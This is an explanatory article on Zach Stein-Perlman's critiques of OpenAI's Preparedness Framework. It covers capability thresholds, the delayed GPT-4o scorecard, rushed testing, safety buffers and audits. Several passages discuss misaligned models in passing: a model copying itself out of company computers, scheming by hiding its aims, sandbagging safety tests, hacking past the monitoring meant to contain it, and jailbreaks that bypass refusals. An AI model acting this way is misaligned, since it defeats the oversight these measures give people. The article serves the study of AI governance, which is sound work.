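# Zach Stein-Perlman's critiques of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

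## The first framework and Stein-Perlman's first reading of it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or develops it further. OpenAI published the first version, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. By August 2026 it was rewriting the policy again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

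Zach Stein-Perlman has commented on the framework since the day it appeared, mostly on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. In April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a one-man website that lists what AI companies should do for safety and scores what they are doing. The site also tracks the companies' commitments. He later rebuilt the scores, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

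Stein-Perlman set out his general case for public commitments in a post of 31 May 2024. He argued that a company that has found a good safety measure should usually take it, announce it and show that it is following through. Announcing the measure makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it some credit and may lead other companies to copy it. Since people disagree about how dangerous AI is, he recommended promises that take effect only when particular warning signs appear. For measures that are burdensome and do little good if one company acts alone, he wanted companies to promise to act once all the other leading companies give assurances that they will too. He also asked companies to separate explanations of their plans from binding commitments. He listed good promises that no company had yet made, including one to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape.

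In September 2023, before OpenAI published its framework, ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, described the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company states in advance which test results will require it to add protections or stop. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had just published one. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists judged that OpenAI's document had the same structure under new terminology.

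### How the first version worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It divided this risk into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and do AI research without people. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for dangers outside these categories.

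Every category had four levels, from Low to Critical. In cybersecurity, a Low model helps an attacker only with chores such as translation. A Medium model makes skilled operators markedly faster, for example by halving the time they need to turn a known flaw into an attack. At High, a model equipped with tools can, with no human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and demonstrate how to exploit them, or it can carry out a whole attack once somebody hands it a detailed strategy. A Critical model can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", or can devise and execute a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from nothing more than a stated goal. (OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, when, as the company announced in *Path to Astra*, its Astra model met a later wording of the threshold.)

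OpenAI would score a model twice in each category. One score was for the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form the company knew how to produce. The other was for the model with mitigations in place, such as training it to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data or limiting access to trusted users. The worst category set the rules for the whole model:

| Level | Score before mitigations | Score after mitigations |
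|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | No special duty | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model | OpenAI may develop the model further but may not deploy it |
| Critical | The same security duty, plus evidence that the model will not start Critical-level tasks on its own | OpenAI must stop improving the model's capabilities; safety work may continue |

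The line between Low and Medium therefore has no practical effect. OpenAI got this wrong in 2024, when it wrote in a blog post and a tweet that it would hold back any model that crossed a "medium" threshold until it had added safeguards. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, his page of brief LessWrong posts, that only the High and Critical thresholds matter under the framework. He thought OpenAI had made a mistake rather than lied, because the error was so easy to catch.

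Even after a Critical score, the framework allowed OpenAI to keep improving capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it would do so only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe, and its own people would give that assurance.

Four parties inside the company had a part in such decisions. A Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote a monthly report. (The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists; see Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.) The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, weighed the team's evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The board of directors received the reports automatically and could reverse a decision or order a different one.

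OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting its models and now forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team asks for an urgent review. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI then suspends training of that model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at High or below, and strengthens security against anyone now likely to want to steal the model.

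Much depended on the chief executive. Company leadership appointed the advisory group's members and chair, in consultation with the board, and could decide without the group, which OpenAI said had no power to "filibuster". The board's power to reverse decisions, which Reuters put in the headline of *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), was the only check in the framework that could bind the chief executive. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the framework section by section in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed that power but complained that nobody held a veto over going ahead. He wanted all four bodies to sign off on any risky release.

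### Praise, mostly retracted a day later

Stein-Perlman posted *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023) on the day OpenAI published the framework. He called it "a good day for AI safety" and expected to be happy with the finished version. He liked the basic design, in which OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities, had decided in advance how the results would affect security, release and further development, and had made these commitments public so that others could hold it to them. He also welcomed the board's role, since AI companies rarely promised their boards specific information or any specific power beyond removing the chief executive. He inferred from the detail on how OpenAI would update the document and watch for real-world misuse that its staff had thought seriously about safety, but added that an outsider could not tell whether the procedures would work.

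A day later he edited the post, adding a note near the top. The structure still seemed good to him, but he now thought the High and Critical thresholds in every category were "way too high", and that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without scoring Critical in any of them. If he was right, he wrote, this was a fatal flaw in such a framework. He asked for counterarguments and called his praise "mostly retracted; oops". He still preferred the framework to having none, and hoped OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version.

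He referred readers to the four pages of definitions and did not describe a scenario. The definitions give his worry some support. Under the phrase "all software projects", a model that could break into most but not all of the world's software, and that needed a person to supply the strategy, would score High, and OpenAI could keep making it more capable. In the autonomy category, a model can score Critical if it can copy itself out of the company's computers past existing security, and OpenAI itself commented that controlling a model at that level "would be very difficult". A threshold meant to prevent a loss of control should be some way below the point where control is already doubtful. OpenAI also conceded that the four kinds of risk were likely to interact, yet a model at High in all four faced the same restrictions as a model at High in one.

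The framework already contained two partial answers to this criticism. OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and said it would refine them. It also tied the restrictions to forecasts as well as test results, so they would apply before a model on course for Critical reached that level. How much this helps depends on how good the forecasts are, and OpenAI offered little on that beyond a plan to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale.

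Mowshowitz also found the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy too high. In cybersecurity, he would have replaced "all" software projects with a majority, or even a substantial percentage. Unlike Stein-Perlman, he also argued that OpenAI should not count mitigations at all when deciding whether to keep training a Critical model, because nobody knows that training itself is safe at that level.

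### What else he found missing

Stein-Perlman also had less dramatic objections, several of which he repeated in later writing. One was the lack of a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that triggers a test's warning and the level that is dangerous. OpenAI planned to test at least each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, but a model can cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic had addressed this by designing its tests to trigger slightly below the capabilities it worried about. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's forecasting was not a real substitute, and suggested that OpenAI commit to treating a model as High once it came close to High. He was careful not to overstate the problem, since a low threshold without a buffer can be safer than a high threshold with one.

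Stein-Perlman later added a note about the word "deployment". The framework allowed only models at Medium or below to be deployed, but in a footnote to the introduction OpenAI explained deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". If that meaning applies to the rule, which he granted was not explicit in the text, OpenAI's staff could use a High model in their own work once the security measures were in place. Under Anthropic's policy, internal use counted as deployment. The difference matters most for a model that might do harm on its own initiative, because it could do so without being released externally.

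The first version of the framework dealt mainly with misuse, meaning people using a model to cause harm. It had only one sentence on alignment, the problem of getting a model to act as its makers intend. To protect against Critical risk, OpenAI would need "dependable evidence" that a model was aligned well enough not to begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instruction. In 2023 Stein-Perlman found the focus on misuse "reasonable for now" and asked only that OpenAI eventually say what evidence would be enough. He wanted companies to test whether their safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them, and to do so before any model could cause a catastrophe by scheming, that is, by hiding its own aims. By April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he was calling the passage on alignment "one extremely frustrating sentence".

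Stein-Perlman also could not tell what the framework meant for models that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its main backer. If OpenAI had to hand over its models and Microsoft was free to release them, even an excellent framework would not keep a dangerous model off the market. The framework's closest reference to this issue was "alerting distribution partners", an item in a list of possible mitigations.

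He also noticed how unfinished the document was. OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, but the framework's tests were only illustrations and the promised public scorecard did not yet exist, so it was unclear what the company was actually doing.

### A voluntary policy, and three questions about it

No law required OpenAI to publish the framework. The company presented it as one way of meeting the voluntary AI safety commitments it had made in July 2023, and OpenAI (2025) still listed it as such in an update for the Paris AI summit. The framework also allowed OpenAI to change its rules, including by loosening them, through a set procedure. A team proposes new wording with the evidence for and against it, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal, leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

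The later critiques raise three separate questions. One is whether the rules are strong enough for the danger. The December 2023 retraction was an answer to that question, and it would stand even if OpenAI had kept every promise.

Whether a revision weakened the rules can depend on the clause. In the 2025 rewrite, for instance, OpenAI reduced the four levels to two and moved persuasion out of the framework, but Stein-Perlman thought the new text was much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, were harsher about the general direction. They concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI and three other companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

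Outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed its framework only where the text is specific enough and the company discloses enough information. Stein-Perlman found such a case in May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. OpenAI said the model scored no higher than Medium in any category, but did not publish the category-by-category scores it had promised.

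## Testing and disclosure: promises missed, kept and dropped

### The GPT-4o scorecard

OpenAI had promised to update its scorecard frequently, and the first version of the framework included a template with example ratings. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it published one sentence instead of a scorecard, and that sentence did not make clear whether the model was rated Medium in one category or in all four.

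Stein-Perlman complained on LessWrong that OpenAI was taking credit for a framework it was not following. He considered the missing scorecard a clear breach because OpenAI had explicitly committed to publishing it. The failure to publish its tests was a less clear breach because the framework only suggested that OpenAI would do so, although the company had separately promised the White House that it would report on safety tests for significant new models. When another commenter accused OpenAI of deliberate deception, Stein-Perlman disagreed and said the company might never have decided whether the model was Low or Medium in some categories.

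In late July OpenAI added a section called "Risk Scorecard" to its GPT-4o web page. It gave a single overall rating, Medium both before and after mitigations, but still no ratings by category. The section was dated 8 May 2024, but Stein-Perlman compared archived copies of the page and found the text in the copy from 26 July but not in one from two days earlier. He was most frustrated that OpenAI claimed to have implemented the framework and never admitted that it was falling short. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if the company had said it was behind schedule and explained its plan.

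Five days after that complaint, on 8 August, OpenAI published the ratings in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's testing and safeguards. OpenAI rated the model Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline Medium for persuasion. The report also described the tests. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 tasks from hacking competitions. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. Persuasion crossed into Medium because the model's political articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professionally written articles in three of twelve cases, though not in aggregate.

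Stein-Perlman welcomed the card in a post also called *GPT-4o system card*, which began "At last." He thought the cybersecurity set-up sounded good but wished OpenAI had shared the tasks, or a random sample of them. He also noticed that a graph of the biology results showed GPT-4o clearly helping people with tasks relevant to making a biological threat, which OpenAI had not said in the text. In an update to his earlier complaint, he credited OpenAI with publishing the scorecard it had promised, apart from a row for unknown risks that had never made sense to him. The card fell slightly short of the original wording because OpenAI gave each category one score instead of separate scores before and after mitigations, though this mattered little for a model already at Medium or below.

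OpenAI therefore missed the promise for about three months and then largely kept it. The delay did not affect whether the framework allowed the launch, since models rated Medium could be released anyway. But during those months, people were using GPT-4o while nobody outside OpenAI could examine the evidence behind its rating.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not contain the word "scorecard". OpenAI said when it announced the new version that the scorecard had become the Capabilities Report, an internal document for the Safety Advisory Group, and that the company would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. In the framework, OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of testing, the results for each Tracked Category (a capability area with binding thresholds) and the reasons for the decision to deploy. It may redact or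 summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the disclosure promise "nice" but took it to mean that OpenAI would keep sharing what it already shared, which he considered inadequate. He also noted that the promise leaves out the new Research Categories, areas that OpenAI studies without binding thresholds. One of these is Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. He thought this might be the crucial capability for deciding when OpenAI must guard against a misaligned model.

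### One week of tests

In July 2024, before the system card appeared, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. According to the article, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the article's three anonymous sources said.

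OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. He had agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team had also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. But it had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The lack of time for review is a more serious problem than the lack of time for testing, because the fallback plan is useful only if somebody notices an alarming result before the launch.

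Stein-Perlman wrote that a company need not test the final model at all if it has tested a recent version and its tests have a large enough safety buffer. He objected that OpenAI still had no such buffer, which he had found missing from its framework in 2023. As he read it, the framework relied entirely on testing the final model well, so a rushed final test weakened the plan. He later added that the text was ambiguous, because OpenAI had explicitly committed to tests at intervals during training but had perhaps only strongly implied that it would test every final model.

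Since then, OpenAI has relied on tests of slightly earlier versions of its models. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports dangerous-capability tests of a "near-final" version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran two persuasion studies with human participants on a near-final version of o3-mini and judged that the results still held for the release. Stein-Perlman considered this practice acceptable, but OpenAI did not state what margin made it safe.

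### Why a test needs a safety buffer

A test of a dangerous capability shows what a model did with particular prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Someone with better tools, more patience or the means to train the model further may get it to do more, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. But to clear a model for release, a company needs some assurance of an upper bound.

METR's test of an early version of o1, described in the same system card, shows how far a model's test results can fall short of its abilities. METR ran o1 inside an agent program, which lets a model use tools and act in steps. With a simple program, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the program, partly by having o1 choose among six options at every step, it did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still judged that around 70% of the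 remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused the tools provided, and did not consider its result a good upper bound on the model's abilities.

OpenAI has repeatedly acknowledged that its tests may understate what a model can do. In the o3-mini card, it wrote that further prompting, fine-tuning or different supporting software was "likely" to bring out behaviour beyond what its tests had found. In version 2, OpenAI again calls a single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments, but does not explain how. Stein-Perlman replied that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities", and that a company can do so by adding to its results a conservative estimate of what better elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) would achieve.

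An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 42%. If better tools and extra training have raised earlier models' scores by as much as 20 points, the upper estimate for the new model is 62%, and the company should treat it as dangerous. A model that scored 30% would have an upper estimate of 50%. If the company expected the last weeks of training to add at most 5 points, it could release the finished model without repeating the test, because 55% is still below the 60% threshold.

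The method depends on a good estimate of the margin, and nobody can directly measure how much more a better test would find. Too small a margin gives false reassurance, while a very large one would impose safeguards on harmless models. Still, outsiders can dispute a published margin, which they cannot do with a mere promise to consider uncertainty.

Version 2 has two ideas close to a buffer. OpenAI will set "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, and it could deliberately set them low. It also lists a "conservative upper bound" on a model's true performance as one possible response to sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in safety tests than it would in real use. This is Stein-Perlman's method, but OpenAI proposes it only for sandbagging, a Research Category, and not for the ordinary case in which testers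 fail to find the best prompt.

Version 2 also keeps the requirement to test before deployment. Stein-Perlman thought this encouraged more rushed testing, since OpenAI had hurried tests before to avoid delaying a launch. He considered delays costly and usually unnecessary, and thought that if OpenAI was not going to accept them, it should adopt a buffer rather than insist on finishing every test before launch.

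### Did OpenAI test fine-tuned models?

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no mitigations in place. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A group that obtained a model and wanted to make a pathogen could fine-tune it on laboratory protocols, so a test of the ordinary model might underestimate the danger. In April 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had ignored this promise.

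OpenAI's own statements are inconsistent with such an unqualified claim. At the GPT-4o launch, it said it had used custom fine-tuning and prompts to bring out the model's capabilities. In the system card three months later, it wrote of "custom training where relevant" and described one case in detail. For the biology test, it randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that it had specially trained to answer dangerous biological questions without refusing.

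OpenAI again listed custom training among its methods for o1 and o3-mini. It said the research versions of o3-mini were trained to be helpful even when a request was unsafe. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) listed only custom prompting and scaffolding (the supporting software around a model), and said that fine-tuning, among other things, might reveal further capabilities. OpenAI did not regard GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, and the model scored below o1 on most of the tests, which may be why the company did less.

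Training a model not to refuse is different from training it to be better at a dangerous task. Tests of the research version of GPT-4o show roughly what a user could learn if the model's refusals failed, but not what the model could do after a skilled group had trained it on virology or on breaking into computers. "Designed for the particular misuse vector" more naturally refers to that second kind of training. The general descriptions of method in the cards for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini do not make clear whether "custom training" ever included it. "Ignored" is therefore too strong if it means that OpenAI tested no specially trained models, but these descriptions do not show that OpenAI kept the promise as written.

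Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler* page, was more cautious. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he credited OpenAI as the only company to commit to testing task-specific versions of its models, but found limited evidence that it had kept that commitment.

OpenAI's promise is narrower in version 2. It says it will test with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can alter. The reasoning is that testers should imitate the access an attacker will have, and someone who can only send questions to OpenAI's servers cannot retrain the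 model. If OpenAI starts to offer fine-tuning to customers, that change may require a new assessment under version 2.

Theft is the weak point in this reasoning. OpenAI also uses the test results to decide how well it must protect the model's weights, and anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model. Testing without fine-tuning could therefore understate the danger from theft.

### Audits and outside tests

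In the first version, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests and the corresponding mitigations. The auditors would either reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methods, "at a cadence specified by the SAG" (the Safety Advisory Group) or whenever OpenAI's leadership or board asked. In one of the document's hypothetical cases, OpenAI added that the audits assumed it could find qualified auditors.

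In July 2024 Stein-Perlman listed the lack of audits as a possible problem with the GPT-4o launch, but noted that OpenAI had not committed to any particular frequency. In April 2025 he quoted the promise without the clause about frequency and wrote that "OpenAI ignored that commitment". The two statements are compatible. OpenAI had set no deadline to miss, but sixteen months and several scorecards without an audit would be hard to reconcile with the promise that the tests "will be audited". The omitted clause still matters because it let OpenAI decide the timing.

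OpenAI brought in two outside groups to test GPT-4o, but neither audited OpenAI's own tests. An audit would have checked whether OpenAI had properly run and correctly reported its tests on subjects such as biology and persuasion. METR instead ran the model through its own 86 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, research and similar work, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both groups did this work after OpenAI had released the text version of the model. Stein-Perlman called this "better than nothing" and said that testing before deployment would be much better.

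Later arrangements came closer to an audit. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their findings out of its system card. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave METR seven days with an earlier version of the model, a subset of its internal results and some help interpreting them. METR ran quick experiments, got results that seemed in line with OpenAI's, and said that checking developers' internal results was a promising direction. The kind of audit OpenAI had promised would have gone further, since METR saw only some of the internal results and did not test the version OpenAI launched.

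Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing, and only when such testing is available and feasible. The same condition applies to outside tests of safeguards. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", meaning that OpenAI now promises less, but its promises are closer to what it had been doing. The new wording also makes a breach almost impossible to prove, because OpenAI can always decide that a deployment did not warrant an outside test.

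### What the change log leaves out

OpenAI attached a log of twelve "key changes" to version 2. OpenAI does not present the log as complete, but it omits some changes to promises that outsiders could have used to check on the company. In the table below, a "no" in the last column means that the change can be seen by comparing the two texts, but Stein-Perlman did not criticize it in his April 2025 post.

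| First version | Version 2 | In OpenAI's change log? | In Stein-Perlman's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on models fine-tuned for a particular misuse | Fine-tuning is an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No, although the log mentions "more detail" on elicitation | Partly: he wrote that OpenAI had ignored the old promise |
| Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them | No | Yes |
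| Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles | No fixed interval | No | No |
| A programme of forecasting | Scattered references to forecasts | No | Yes |
| Monthly risk reports to leadership and the board | Reports tied to particular deployments | No | No |
| Safety drills, at least yearly | No drills | Yes | No |

The first version of the framework tied testing to effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of the same hardware. This was meant to help OpenAI notice new abilities while a model was still in training. Stein-Perlman listed these tests first in his outline of the framework in his 2023 post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Version 2 requires tests before deployment, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that an unfinished model could pose a severe risk.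 OpenAI may have made this change partly because compute has become a worse guide to a model's abilities. It writes that advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training than before. That would justify a different trigger for testing, but OpenAI did not supply one with a fixed interval.

The change makes forecasts more important, because OpenAI now relies partly on them to decide whether to test a model during training at all. Yet Stein-Perlman found that version 2 "hardly mentions" forecasting and thought the old framework was better on this point. Version 2 omits the scaling research planned in the first version, the internal "preparedness roadmap" and the Preparedness team's forecasting duties. It keeps part of the old approach, in that OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.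 OpenAI does not say who will make that judgement or how.

The safety drills are the only item in the table that OpenAI openly dropped. It writes in the log that it is "deprioritizing" them in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. It does not say whether it ever held a drill. Red-teaming can show that a filter fails, whereas the drills were supposed to let the organisation practise handling a fast-moving emergency and see how its responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI staff described those pressures after the GPT-4o launch.

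## Version 2: thresholds, safeguards and the missing standard of proof

OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. In the subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He thought OpenAI now had a clearer idea of how test results and safeguards fit together. Most of his complaints were about what OpenAI had left out, above all how well a safeguard has to work.

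Version 2 is about "severe harm". The financial threshold is the same as in OpenAI's earlier definition of catastrophic risk, but the threshold for people killed or gravely injured is now in the thousands. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI found that three areas met all five criteria.

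### What High and Critical trigger

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role in its work. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical one creates an unprecedented route to such harm.

| Tracked Category | High threshold | What High requires | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in making a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
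| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
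| AI self-improvement | The model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024 | Security controls | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Stein-Perlman was moderately worried about these thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. He found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and feared that models might "massively boost humans" before they automated anything. A tool that let a small gang do the work of a large one would be dangerous even if people still made every decision. OpenAI's wording leaves some room to count such a tool as High, because the word "including" presents automation as only one way of removing bottlenecks. But both of OpenAI's examples involve automation, and OpenAI does not specify how much help to a human attacker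 would be enough. Stein-Perlman thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high".

Stein-Perlman could not tell whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them, to count as High in biology. Among 100,000 people with basic technical training, that is the difference between ten potential attackers and 100,000. A company could run a careful experiment with novices and still not know which result should count as High.

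He still considered misuse in both areas relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is weaker for biology, where the first successful misuse could be severe, and it does not apply if someone has stolen the model's weights.

The High threshold for self-improvement seemed "not too high" to Stein-Perlman, since models below it were not frightening in this respect. But version 2 requires only protection against theft at this level, even though such a model would be doing a large amount of OpenAI's research work. He tentatively wished that using the model inside the company also triggered misalignment safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI says several of the categories pose misalignment risks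 but requires the safeguards in only one.

OpenAI chose cybersecurity because a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods could get past the restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. Stein-Perlman was unsure whether the safeguards would apply to a model that was good at hacking but couldn't act alone for long periods, and this question later became a dispute over a launch. He welcomed the attention to internal use. In 2023 he had worried that the framework's restrictions on deployment might cover only external releases, but version 2 explicitly covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

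OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what these were. The company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Mowshowitz thought the halt could come too late for self-improvement. One of the two signs of the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, so that a jump as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 takes about four weeks. He calculated that at least three further generations of models would have passed before OpenAI could confirm this, and probably four or more, because each would speed up work on the next. The other sign, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but he considered that threshold very high too.

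The halt rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company introduced stricter controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI had therefore specified some safeguards, but version 2 does not describe a "Critical standard", so readers cannot use it to judge whether those safeguards met one. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework.

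### When is a safeguard good enough?

Under the first version, OpenAI planned to check its mitigations by repeating the dangerous-capability tests with the mitigations in place, and to conclude that the risk was low if the model scored low. Stein-Perlman called this approach "deeply confused". A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test of such questions, but that shows only that the safeguard works against people who don't try to get round it. An attacker can use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the refusals.

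OpenAI dropped the method in version 2, calling it "flawed" in the change log. It now plans to list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works. The results go into a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI can argue that it has guarded against misuse because the model resists jailbreaks, because monitoring will catch abusers in time, or because only trustworthy people have access.

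Stein-Perlman considered these approaches valid but objected to one kind of evidence OpenAI suggested, the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments. A low number is weak evidence about whether one sophisticated team could repeatedly break a new model. He allowed that the number might be useful if the danger came only from a hundred different teams misusing the model and a few successes were tolerable.

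Stein-Perlman's main objection was that OpenAI never says how strong the evidence must be. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He replied that this sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level", so it doesn't specify what a High model in particular needs. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of assurance.

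In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. The new procedure is more demanding. OpenAI must set an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard, but version 2 doesn't include any of these thresholds. Its examples call for monitors with a "high recall rate", meaning that they catch most harmful actions, but don't specify a rate.

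In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, though this does not mean that one attacker in twelve would succeed, because OpenAI also uses monitoring and restricts access. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together sufficiently minimised the risk. A reader of version 2 cannot tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate should have been enough, or whether OpenAI would also have accepted 80%.

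OpenAI has a case for leaving the numbers out. It writes that many of the techniques need further research and that its examples are not a checklist. A percentage chosen in 2025 might not have suited the models or attacks of 2026. But OpenAI could have described the required evidence in other terms, such as how long a safeguard must withstand a skilled team's attempts to break it, or promised to publish each efficacy threshold before testing.

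In September 2026 OpenAI moved closer to what Stein-Perlman had wanted, at least for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them.

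### Five claims about a misaligned model

The lack of a standard of proof matters most for misalignment. OpenAI lists five claims it could make to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. It must cover every plausible known route to such harm with "one or more" of these claims, so a single claim may be enough.

| Claim | What OpenAI would need to show | Evidence it suggests | Stein-Perlman's view |
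|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Tests of Long-range Autonomy | Fine, though he might focus on other capabilities |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations, with minimal signs of deception or scheming | Red-teaming; the record of past deployments | Very concerned |
| Instruction alignment | The model reliably follows instructions, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests | Very concerned |
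| System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Red-teamers train or impersonate a hostile agent to see whether monitors catch it | Could be good, but he expects badly flawed assessments |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Attempts to break the restrictions | Could be good, with the same reservation |

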